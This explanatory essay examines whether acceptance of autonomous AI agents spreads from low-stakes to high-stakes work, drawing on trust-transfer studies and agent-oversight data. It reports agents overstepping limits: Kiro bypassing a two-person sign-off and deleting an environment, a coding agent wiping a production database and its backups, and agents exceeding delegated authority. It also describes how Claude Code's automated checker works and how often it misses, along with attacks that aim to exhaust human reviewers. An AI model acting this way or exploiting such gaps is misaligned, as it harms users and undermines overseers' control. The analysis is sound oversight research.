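# Does accepting autonomous AI in low-stakes work lead to accepting it in finance, medicine and military targeting?

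## What the claim says

Sequential normalization is the hypothesis that people first accept autonomous AI in work where mistakes do little harm, and that this acceptance makes it easier to introduce into work where mistakes can lose people money, damage their health or kill them. Most of these systems are AI agents, which are AI models that can use tools to run code, send messages or make payments. Suppose a firm sells furniture online and lends customers the money to buy it. The firm lets an agent edit its website's code without asking anyone first. Little goes wrong, and a few months later the firm has an agent answer customers' emails as well. Many complaints end in a refund, so the firm lets the agent issue refunds. The following year, the firm lets the agent approve loans too.

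"Sequential normalization" is not a standard term, and researchers mostly study its parts separately. Psychologists ask how trust carries over from one task to another, and engineers ask why operators stop watching machines that usually work. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined "normalization of deviance" for how a group comes to see breaking its own safety rules as normal because nothing bad has happened yet.

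For AI agents, the closest existing category is probably "overextension of delegated authority", in which permission that a user gave for one purpose gradually comes to cover others. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found it in 44 of the 695 documented failures they examined in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. In December 2025, for instance, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access when it took on a bug fix. That access included the engineer's place in the approval process, so the agent got past the two-person sign-off normally required for changes to live systems. It deleted and recreated an environment, and a service of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, went down in mainland China for roughly 13 hours. This case involved permissions spreading within one company, which is much narrower than a change in what people find acceptable. Because the cases come from public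 collections of incidents, they show that overextension happens but can't be used to estimate how often.

### Autonomy, approval and stakes

Autonomy means how far an AI system acts without a person directing or approving each step. It depends on how a model is deployed, not only on the model itself. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, ranks agents from least to most autonomous by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Its main point is that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy and can do so separately from its capability. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a program that only does arithmetic has a lot if it runs all day unsupervised.

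Two arrangements matter most for the furniture firm. Under prior approval, the agent prepares a refund and a clerk must agree before any money leaves. Under monitoring, the agent pays the refund itself while the clerk watches the payments and can halt them. When the clerk is at lunch, refunds wait under prior approval but still go out under monitoring. For loans, the choice of arrangement determines whether an officer sees a bad loan before or after the customer has the money.

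Monitoring is also useful only when someone has time to intervene. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent that deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds, which was too fast for anyone to have used a stop button.

Real deployments often mix the two, for example by requiring approval for large refunds and monitoring small ones. At a further stage, a person only reads a summary afterwards, which is not monitoring in the sense used here because the person can no longer stop the action.

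An oversight norm is a shared rule or habit about who must check an AI system's decisions, when and how closely. The two-person sign-off at AWS was one, and a clerk's habit of opening the customer's file before agreeing to a refund is another. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) defines oversight as supervising agents so that people can recognize and address their failures. By that definition, a clerk who clicks "approve" without reading has followed the rule without overseeing the system, so the fact that a rule still exists doesn't show that oversight is happening.

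Stakes depend on how much harm an error can do, how far it spreads and whether anyone can undo it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) similarly distinguishes reversible tasks, such as drafting an email, from irreversible ones, such as sending an email, executing a trade or deleting a database. The paper also considers how hard the result is to check. A test can show within minutes whether code runs, but it may take years to find out whether a loan was sound, and a wrongly refused applicant may never learn of the mistake.

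So the stakes in the furniture firm's sequence do rise, but they do not start at the lowest level. Coding counts as low-stakes because programmers keep earlier versions of their files and can usually undo a bad edit, but it is harder to undo the edit's effects while it was live. Wang and colleagues report that the agent of Lovable, a service that builds applications from plain-language requests, wrote a login check with inverted logic, which let in the people it should have kept out. More than 170 applications went out with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

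Code can be hostile as well as faulty. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) scored nearly a million agent actions for risk on a scale from 1 to 10. Actions that built backdoors, disguised as ordinary features, to steal access keys were among the riskiest groups, at 6.0. Anthropic believes many of these actions were tests. It judged only 0.8% of all actions irreversible.

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) accordingly recommends quick review for routine code updates and closer scrutiny for changes to authentication, cryptography, infrastructure or the pipelines that release software. An agent that can change the furniture firm's login system can do more harm than one that refunds the price of a chair. A firm that treats all coding as safe has therefore failed to decide which changes need closer scrutiny, before any acceptance could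 carry over from another field.

### Three claims in one

Sequential normalization bundles together three claims:

1. Acceptance transfers. Experience with AI in one field makes people or institutions more willing to let it act in another.
2. Oversight weakens on the way. Checks become looser, rarer or more formal than real as autonomy spreads or time passes.
3. The end point is dangerous.

Any of these can be true without the others. The furniture firm might become more accepting of agents with each success and still assign two officers to each loan, so that acceptance transfers while oversight tightens. Its refund clerks might grow careless even if the firm never goes into lending. Or the firm might buy a bad loan agent on its first day in business and end up in a dangerous position without having used agents in low-stakes work first.

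The best evidence that acceptance transfers would come from comparing two similar groups of loan managers, only one of which had worked with coding agents. Both groups would be offered the same loan agent with the same track record. If the experienced group gave it more freedom, their acceptance would have carried over. A board paper that used the refund agent's success to justify the loan agent would be weaker evidence, since people do not always write down their real reasons.

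Some people readily accept AI in one task but limit it strictly in another, which is evidence against the claim. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) gathered 1,535 responses from 448 software developers on how much autonomy they would accept in different parts of their work. They welcomed AI for a wide range of tasks, including tidying code and writing tests. In work on the systems themselves, most would delegate bounded tasks but keep the judgments that depend on context. One refused to hand over "final judgment calls on ambiguous or high-stakes decisions". These responses count against the simplest version of the claim, that familiarity with AI makes people equally willing to accept it everywhere. But the survey covers one profession at one time, so it can't show whether developers' limits will hold or gradually loosen.

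A drop in checking does not by itself show that oversight has weakened. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people supervise agents, participants adjusted their effort to the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Some deliberately left low-priority work unexamined. A clerk who skims ten-dollar refunds but reads loan files line by line is still checking carefully where the stakes are high. The claim requires the clerk to start skimming the loan files too, or to keep reading them but catch less. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, expect something like this, arguing that long use of AI wears down the skills people need to supervise it.

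A firm could test this by planting equally serious errors at intervals and counting how many its reviewers catch. A falling count would support the claim, and a steady one would be evidence against it. Norm transfer would also be evidence against it. This happens when a new field adopts checks that are at least as strict, relative to its stakes, as those in the field where AI first worked autonomously.

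Whether autonomous AI is dangerous in a field such as finance depends on how often it errs compared with the people it replaced, how much damage an error does before anyone notices, and whether anyone can reverse it. It doesn't depend on how the AI came to be accepted there. If an AI loan agent makes fewer mistakes than loan officers did, and applicants can appeal its refusals to a person, that is evidence against danger even if the firm came to use it purely out of habit. The most serious version of the fear, that people lose control of AI altogether, would require much more than a lender using AI carelessly.

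### Strategy, drift and staged rollout

A sequence like the furniture firm's may be deliberate. A developer may sell coding agents first so that customers are at ease with the product by the time it handles their money. An agency may start with its own paperwork before it automates decisions about benefits, and an army may put AI assistants in its offices before its command posts.

At least one developer openly plans to expand its AI's autonomy. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, the company expects to extend autonomy "across an increasing range of situations" as research and infrastructure give it grounds for trust. This plan is not evidence that Anthropic means to use people's comfort with AI in coding to overcome their resistance elsewhere. The document ties autonomy to the type of situation and the level of risk. Anthropic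 also writes of accumulating the experience needed to establish trust, but does not settle whether experience in one type of situation may count towards another, which is the question in dispute over acceptance transfer.

This drift can happen without anyone planning it. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, relays the security researcher Johann Rehberger's argument that Vaughan's idea already applies, because companies treat the output of language models as reliable when it is not, and get away with it for a while. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) gives two causes of the drift. People stop properly checking a system that is usually right, and once a machine works in seconds, human approval becomes a bottleneck that someone will eventually remove. An interviewee in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* pointed out that running both agents and people costs more than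 running the agents alone, so there is always a temptation to drop the people.

Staged rollout can look identical from outside because it also starts small and moves to riskier work, but evidence from the new field justifies each step. The furniture firm would first run its agent on old loan applications whose outcomes it knew, then let it advise loan officers, then let it approve the smallest loans. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes certificates on this principle. An outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy for an agent with particular tools in a particular environment, and the developer would have to renew the certificate if either changed. An agent's good record in a code repository would therefore not count towards certification for approving loans.

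Staged rollout must also let a firm reduce an agent's authority. AWS describes a design in which every agent starts in the lowest tier of trust, under the rule "Promote slowly, demote immediately". Similarly, *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes shrinking an agent's authority whenever the evidence behind it no longer applies. A firm can announce such a design without following it. A move from refunds to loans was staged if the firm's file on that decision contains results on loans, and not if it contains only a year of good results on refunds.

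### The rival explanation

Autonomy may also spread because the systems improved. The furniture firm may have kept loans from its agent in the first year because the agent judged them badly, and handed them over in the second because a better agent judged them well. In that case, habit played no part in the decision. This is a strong explanation, and it could apply to every case in which autonomy has spread.

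AI systems have improved. SWE-bench tests whether they can repair real faults in open-source software. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), the best system solved under 5% of the problems in 2023, and the leading ones now solve well over 90% on a human-checked version. People also seem to respond to competence. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which a robot's competence was the main factor in their willingness to delegate to it.

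The rival explanation accounts for only part of the early caution. When OpenAI was preparing an agent for release in early 2025, Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming* reported that existing agents were mostly confined to monotonous work such as coding and expense reports. It attributed this to technical limits and developers' wariness of high stakes. Better systems remove the technical limits, but the wariness could fade either because the systems proved reliable or merely because time passed.

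Anthropic's figures are the closest thing to a direct test. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest uninterrupted stretches of work by its coding agent, Claude Code, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across the releases of new models. Anthropic argues that improved capability alone would have produced a jump at each release, so users' growing trust probably played a part. This inference is reasonable but weak, because it rests on the longest one in a thousand stretches, while the typical stretch stayed at around 45 seconds. The product was also improving daily between releases, and users may have been giving it bigger jobs. Among Anthropic's own staff, success on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This could have happened because the agent deserved more trust or because people were simply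 getting used to it.

To tell whether better systems or people's experience with them leads to wider acceptance, researchers have to hold one fixed and vary the other. Outside experiments, both change at once, but the reason for a decision can help separate them because competence does not automatically carry over between fields. A better score at repairing software is no evidence of better judgment about credit. If a lender hands loan decisions to an agent after seeing its results on loans, improvement is enough to explain the choice. If the lender does so because the agent writes good code, acceptance has spread from software to lending, even though the agent's coding did improve.

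## How people carry trust from one task to another

Experiments can keep an AI the same and vary only what people have seen it do, which separates the effect of that experience on trust from the effect of improvements in the AI.

The idea that trust carries over is older than AI agents. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) traces trust transfer theory to research on marketing and online shopping. When people meet something new, they rely on their trust in a brand, an institution or a technology they already know. A customer who trusts a bank may trust its app before opening it.

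In most of these experiments, trust means believing that the system will do a task correctly. Acceptance requires more, because someone may expect an agent to write a good email and still want to read it before it goes out.

### Similar and dissimilar tasks

*Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2019) reports an early study, first presented in 2018. The researchers recruited 32 people, partly through flyers on a university campus, and ran the same procedure in two settings. In a mock apartment, a real robot picked up objects or moved around the room. In virtual reality, a self-driving car parked or handled junctions, roundabouts and merging lanes.

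Participants first sorted the tasks by type and difficulty. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the robot to succeed at three of the tasks, watched it either succeed or fail at two others, and rated the three again.

Trust spread mostly between similar tasks. In the apartment, people's trust in a task of the same type ended up an average of 0.28 points from their trust in the task they had watched. For a task of the other type, the gap was 1.78 points. People who saw the robot pick up a bottle learned a lot about whether it could pick up a can, but much less about whether it could get around a room. Trust in the other type of task still shifted in both settings, by more than chance would explain.

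That smaller effect is the one that matters for sequential normalization, but the experiment tested it only between picking things up and moving around, which were both jobs for one robot in one room. Soh and colleagues did not test whether watching the household robot changed anyone's trust in the car, which would have been closer to the move from coding to lending.

After people saw the robot succeed, their trust also carried over more from hard tasks to easier ones than from easy tasks to harder ones. In the driving setting, the average gap in trust was 1.25 points for easier tasks and 2.43 for harder ones. After failures, doubt seemed to spread more to harder tasks than to easier ones, but that result was not statistically significant.

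If high-stakes work also looks harder, this asymmetry is evidence against sequential normalization, because an agent's success with refunds should do little to persuade people to let it handle loans. But some low-stakes work also looks hard. Most people find coding difficult, even though programmers can undo most of their mistakes. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) found that people treat an AI's success at tasks humans find difficult as strong evidence of how well it performs overall. A good coding agent might therefore raise expectations in other fields more than a good customer service agent would, though this is a guess, since neither study tested it with coding agents.

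Soh and colleagues also turned their findings into mathematical models, including one in which a person holds a belief about the robot's chance of success at every task. The person revises all these beliefs together using Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. The strength of the link between two tasks is exp(−d²), where d measures how different they seem. The link is 1 for identical tasks, 0.37 when d is 1 and 0.02 when d is 2. In this model, trust transfer is a sensible way to use evidence about one task to judge a similar one.

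### How much of a belief carries over

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) provides the most detailed measurement of how people carry trust from one task to another. In the study, 240 American adults worked with one simulated assistant on three kinds of task: spotting grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

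Each participant did ten rounds of each task, with the tasks in random order, for 7,200 rounds in all. In every round they either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

Participants carried some of their belief about the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. Those whose belief was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next 3 to 4 points higher, depending on the statistical model. Within a task, they revised their beliefs in the direction of the evidence, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule requires.

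Suppose two people have used the same AI for coding. One concludes that it is right 90% of the time, and the other 60%. If beliefs carry over at the same rate, their initial estimates of its accuracy on a medical task will differ by 9 to 12 points, although neither has seen it do medical work.

Say the more impressed user starts at 80%. How quickly should that belief change? Biswas and colleagues used the Beta-Binomial model, which treats a belief as a tally of imagined past answers. If the 80% belief carries the weight of 10 observations, the tally is 8 right and 2 wrong. Each new answer joins the tally:

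new belief = (imagined right + observed right) ÷ (imagined total + observed total)

The AI now answers five medical questions and gets two right. The tally becomes 10 right out of 15, so Bayes' rule lowers the estimated accuracy by 13.3 points, to 66.7%. A user who updates at half that rate lowers the estimate by only 6.7 points, to 73.3%. If this user lets the AI act alone whenever its accuracy seems to be at least 70%, slow updating allows it to keep acting alone after getting three of the five medical questions wrong.

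More evidence narrows the error slowly. After 20 answers with 8 right, Bayes' rule gives 53.3%, while the half-rate user is still at 66.7%. The weight of the starting belief also matters. If the original 80% had carried the weight of 40 observations, Bayes' rule would still have given 75.6% after the first five answers. The researchers estimated this weight for each participant by asking what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and if it were wrong.

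Slow updating also preserves unjustified distrust. A user who starts at 40% with an excellent medical AI will take too long to appreciate it.

The effect on behavior is modest. Biswas and colleagues found that a belief 10 points higher raised the odds of letting the AI answer by about a fifth. At that rate, a 12-point gap between our two users would raise the chance of handing over a decision from 50% to about 55%. Among participants with the same belief about the AI, those with more confidence in themselves delegated less, so a doctor could carry high expectations of AI over from coding and still prefer to make the diagnosis alone.

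Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over of trust as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. This seems too strict for real systems. A model that follows long instructions well in one job will probably do so in another, and someone with no other information would be right to consider that. Carry-over becomes an error when people assume that an AI's abilities are more closely related than they are.

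### Experience or optimism?

Someone who is generally optimistic about machines would produce much the same pattern without learning anything. They would think well of the AI after the grammar task and expect good things of it in travel planning. Biswas and colleagues asked participants beforehand how readily they trusted automation. Each extra point on the five-point scale went with a starting belief 8.4 points higher, nearly as large as the gap between our two coders.

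The researchers also compared each participant only with themselves, to remove stable differences in optimism between people. The carry-over from a 10-point higher belief then fell to 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. This casts serious doubt on the 3-to-4-point figure, but it is not conclusive because the check had only two observations per person. The check probably also understates carry-over, since a person's starting belief in the second task affects the belief they take into the third.

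The random order of the tasks provides better evidence. Chance decided whether someone came to a new task from the assistant that was right 30% of the time or the one that was right 90% of the time, so optimism can't explain a difference in their starting beliefs. Each extra point of accuracy that people had seen raised their starting belief on the next task by 0.09 points. Coming from the 90% assistant rather than the 30% one would therefore add about 5 points.

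Experience probably carries over, but weakly, because a 60-point difference in performance was followed by only a 5-point difference in expectations. Some of that 5-point difference may come from the tasks themselves, since the poor answers were always on grammar and the good ones always on pictures. Some of the gap between the two coders would probably have existed even if neither had ever used a coding agent.

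### Trust in the agent and permission to act

People may also keep separate limits for separate tasks. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science students OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The students used it for five everyday tasks and rated each task from 1 to 5 on several measures.

Students' trust was lowest, at 3.10, when the agent emailed a professor. This was also the task where they most wanted the agent to ask first, at 4.65. Checking which version of an assignment to hand in had higher stakes but did not cause the same reaction, apparently because students could verify the result. The email seemed to trouble them because other people would see it and nobody could take it back. Students disliked the agent acting without a preview even when they rated its work as successful.

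These results suggest that comfort with an agent does not spread evenly over everything it can do. They are still compatible with Biswas and colleagues' findings, because good experience could raise a student's trust in every task and leave email the least trusted. Pochampally and colleagues could not detect such a rise because they did not vary what students had seen the agent do beforehand.

The study shows why believing an agent is competent is a poor measure of accepting its autonomy. A furniture firm's manager might think the agent judges loans well and still require a signature, because the firm cannot easily recover money it has paid out. It is unclear how long such limits last. Experienced users of coding agents turn on automatic approval more often, but that is a change within one field.

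### When distrust spreads

Distrust after a failure can carry over too, which could slow or stop the sequence. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 people on failures in government. In one, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care had fallen from 56 hours a week to 32. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision, and others that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to get such decisions wrong in Kentucky.

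Participants who read about the algorithm put the likelihood at 5.32 on a seven-point scale, and those who read about the person put it at 4.84. Longoni and colleagues traced the difference to a belief that algorithms are all much alike. The difference disappeared when they told participants that states used different contractors and that the algorithms had little in common.

The difference also disappeared when participants learned that a person would make the final decision in the second state. Participants knew nothing about how well that person would check the system's work, so an institution could win acceptance for a new system after another has failed by promising human review, even if the reviewer catches few errors.

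Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) asked in *One Bad Apple* whether seeing one algorithm perform badly makes people less willing to use unrelated ones. Biswas and colleagues report that it did.

Moral judgments spread in a similar way. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) described an assistant that deliberately installed malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind. In their first experiment, with 720 people, this lowered opinions of the assistant's group, whether the assistant was a chatbot or a human. In the second, with 684 people, the assistant had a name and the group was wider. The misconduct still lowered opinions of AIs in general when the assistant was an AI, but not of humans in general when it was a human.

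These experiments can't show that failures carry over more than successes do, because neither measured the effect of a success. Longoni and colleagues compared an algorithm's failure with a human's failure, and Manoli and colleagues compared a harmful act with a neutral one.

How much trust carries over may depend on the kind of failure or success. *Human Learning about AI* found that people draw strong conclusions when an AI fails at something humans find easy or succeeds at something humans find hard. Across four experiments, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman found that people relied less on algorithms after seeing "blatant" mistakes, which even people with little expertise confidently recognize. If the furniture firm's agent repairs a complicated program and then refunds a customer twice the price of a chair, managers may read a lot into both events. An absurd mistake over a small refund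 could then delay the use of the loan agent more than a subtle and costly mistake in the code would.

Familiarity may also make people more forgiving of an algorithm's errors, which they tend to judge more harshly than identical human ones. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) reports two studies with 1,199 people in which presenting the use of an algorithm as conventional offset this bias. This is close to normalization, in which people mind the same mistake less because the practice is ordinary. But reading that a practice is conventional is different from living with it for years, and the effect may simply correct an unfair standard. It would become dangerous if people excused errors in an algorithm that they would not excuse in a person.

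### Public opinion in different fields

Opinion surveys can reach people outside the laboratory, but a single poll that ranks fields by acceptance shows little about whether trust transfers between them. To test for transfer, researchers have to ask the same population about several fields and repeat the questions over time. If acceptance rose first for coding and later for medicine, and rose most among people who had used coding agents, that would support sequential normalization. If it rose in every field at once, better systems or general enthusiasm could explain the change just as well.

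The questions also need to specify the field and what the AI may do there. Soh and colleagues gave their participants a standard questionnaire about trust in the robot as a whole. Its scores had correlations of 0.93 to 0.94 with trust in the robot on tasks like the ones people had just watched, where 1 is a perfect match, but only 0.5 to 0.6 for tasks of a different type. By the same logic, a poll about trust in "AI" could show growing trust that comes mostly from the uses people know, and be a much weaker guide to whether they would accept an AI prescribing drugs.

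People distinguish between fields when they judge AI. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) describe earlier research by Grankvist and colleagues, who compared attitudes to supportive and autonomous AI in healthcare, finance, education and the workplace. Some preferences appeared in more than one setting, but views of the AI's proper role depended on the setting. Ploug and colleagues found that people wanted certain features before trusting an AI, and that the importance of those features differed between healthcare, finance and law.

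Higher stakes don't always mean lower trust. In an experiment on disclaimers reported in *The Transparency Trap* (2026), participants rated short passages of advice. Medical and wellness passages received the highest average trust rating, 4.15, compared with 3.85 for finance and 3.84 for AI-generated information. Readers could ignore this advice, so the ratings don't show that people would let an AI treat them. But they fit poorly with the idea that the public starts with low trust in medicine and has to learn it from safer fields, and some of the trust may come from medicine itself.

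### From small stakes to real ones

Few experiments move the same people from low-stakes work to work where the stakes are actually high, which is the step that sequential normalization depends on. Soh and colleagues used non-critical tasks, relied on participants' own ratings and deliberately avoided catastrophic failures so nobody would lose all trust in the robot. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, participants who made bad decisions could lose only a bonus of up to £3.

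Kim and colleagues came closer to a consequential setting by asking 166 people to imagine being patients while a technician scanned them for a blood clot, with or without help from an AI. They compared the results with those of 157 people in an earlier study of academic advising. In both fields, a visible mistake by the human expert lowered people's ratings of that expert, and the size of the drop did not differ systematically. So people may react to errors in similar ways at different stakes. But the patients only imagined the danger. The two fields also had different participants, so the comparison did not test whether people carry experience from one field to the other.

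Real stakes could weaken or strengthen the carry-over of trust. A loan officer who might be fired for a bad decision has good reason to ask how the agent has performed on loans and to ignore how well it writes code. An officer with a long queue and no time to examine those results may rely on a general impression of the AI, and carry-over would have the most influence there. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, reviewed more than 100 papers and warned that findings from artificial tasks may not generalize to real applications.

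Another difference is that participants in Biswas and colleagues' experiment saw the right answer after every round, so even slow updating gradually corrected their beliefs. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and a doctor may never hear what happened to a patient who went elsewhere. Without such feedback, a starting belief carried over from another field could last much longer than it did in the experiment. The belief could also fade before anyone acts on it. These experiments moved people straight from one task to the next, but a firm might wait a year after letting its agent handle refunds before letting it handle loans.

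A comparison of loan managers with and without experience of coding agents would be most convincing if researchers assigned that experience at random, because managers who choose to use coding agents are probably already more optimistic about AI. The comparison would also need to run for several months and put real money at risk.

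## How supervision changes as people get used to AI agents

Experiments on trust are short and put little at risk, whereas records of real work with AI agents cover months in which people decide for themselves how closely to supervise. Most published records concern coding agents. As users gain experience, they approve fewer of the agent's actions in advance. Researchers disagree about whether users replace those approvals with another kind of supervision or supervise less overall.

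### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Much of the disagreement is about how to interpret Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, which used two sources of data. In Claude Code, Anthropic could follow whole sessions. Its public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products, covered many more kinds of work, but there Anthropic could see only separate tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending a message). It had no reliable way to join these into sessions.

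Claude Code asked for permission before each command or file change unless the user switched this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20% of their sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. They stopped it in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and its next stop), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

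Anthropic's explanation is that users move from approving each step in advance to monitoring the agent as it works. Someone who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, because they can refuse the next step instead. A programmer at the furniture firm might start by reading each edit the agent proposes for the website, then months later let it work and stop it when it opens the wrong file.

The API data also fit this account, but less well. A person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds, and experienced users may give agents harder tasks. People were least involved where mistakes are probably hardest to spot, although complex tasks aren't necessarily high-stakes.

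Anthropic also counts the agent's own pauses as a form of oversight. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. These pauses only help when the agent detects its own uncertainty.

The rise in automatic approval is weaker evidence of growing trust than it looks. The curve covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted to give the agent more autonomy from the start. The product asked for approval by default, so some of the rise may also come from people finding the setting they had always preferred.

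Users interrupt for reasons other than catching mistakes. They gave missing context or a correction in 32% of interruptions, while in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% users already had the help they needed. If those shares hold for experienced users, they stepped in to correct or inform the agent in about 3 turns out of 100. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users don't interrupt more than 90% of turns, which may be sensible if most turns go well.

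Anthropic was studying its own product with its own model, because it had Claude classify the traffic for privacy reasons. A staff check of a sample found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but that it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. This error makes oversight look better than it was, so the 87% and 67% are upper limits. Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded in the data showing that Anthropic's own staff intervened less as success rose.

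Software accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in the study, while finance, sales and customer service each made up a few percent at most. Since Claude classified almost all the actions as reversible, the study mainly describes how people supervise work they can undo.

### Newer and outside data

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Claude took about five actions per instruction when the user seemed new to the subject and 12 when the user seemed expert.

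Experts' sessions also ended in success, with evidence such as passing tests, about twice as often as novices' sessions. This suggests that delegation isn't necessarily careless, since people who know what they want can safely leave more of the typing to a machine. But Claude also rated users' expertise, partly by what they asked it to verify, so the data can't independently show that experts check more.

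*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside Anthropic, covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in about 4.5% of turns, and this rate stayed stable over time. The agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, so people stopped it more often than it stopped itself, the reverse of Anthropic's finding. The developers in this dataset are early adopters working in public, which may explain part of the difference.

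After roughly 46% of prompts, these users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. The rate was about the same in "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the user kept. Vibe coding sessions grew from under 20% of all sessions in February 2026 to over 50% in the later months.

Vibe-coded changes introduced 0.47 security flaws per thousand lines, compared with 0.12 for code that people wrote themselves. An automatic scanner counted the flaws, and the projects may have differed in other ways. Still, users objected to the agent's work equally often in both kinds of session, even though about four times as many flaws per line got through in the vibe-coded ones, so how often people object is a poor guide to whether they catch important mistakes.

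### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue means that people who have to approve many actions in a row stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's undated engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August.

A high approval rate could mean that people have stopped reading the requests, or that most requests are harmless. If 97% of the requests are harmless, a careful reviewer will approve 97% of them. The rise from 93% could come from better models, different users or less attention.

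In a more direct test, also reported in the August post, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

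The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been more careless than people at work. Anthropic also doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, people who click quickly may have been overrepresented among those who had already seen 50 prompts. But correcting either problem probably wouldn't raise 13.6% to a good result. Most people missed the command even at the start, so the check was already weak before fatigue weakened it further.

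Fatigue also makes it risky to ask for more approvals. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests with one who gets three hundred, and argues that the second may be the less safe arrangement. The share of dangerous actions that human approval stops is:

share stopped = share the system asks about × share the person refuses

Suppose a cautious system asks its user about 95% of dangerous actions, but sends so many requests that the user refuses only 5% of the dangerous ones it asks about. It stops 4.75% of dangerous actions. A more selective system asks about only 60%, but its user is still fresh and refuses 17% of those, so it stops 10.2%. That is more than twice the share, though neither system stops enough. The refusal rates are those of the paid testers, and the other figures are invented.

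An institution can have this problem for a long time without knowing it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "oversight saturation" and notes that it can set in well before any particular failure gets past the reviewers. The furniture firm's refund clerk may be approving everything by reflex in March, and the firm may not find out until November. Attackers could also exploit it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers out before the harmful request arrives.

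### Automated checks instead of people

Anthropic responded by taking most of the approvals away from people. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the current project without review, because programmers can inspect and undo the edits. A second AI model reviews most other actions, including commands and anything that reaches outside the project, and can block them.

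This checker works in two stages. A fast first pass gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If the answer is no, a slower pass reasons about the action before deciding. The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to step in.

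In early tests, the checker blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It also let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but, like the agent, wrongly treated the action as within the authority the user had delegated. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed change does not authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history.

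In the August experiment, auto mode blocked far more of the dangerous commands than people did. Anthropic reports that it blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%, and did no worse as sessions grew longer. People refused only six commands that auto mode would have allowed. Adding one of these reviewers after the automated check would therefore have raised the total from 937 to 943, too small a gain to justify hundreds of interruptions.

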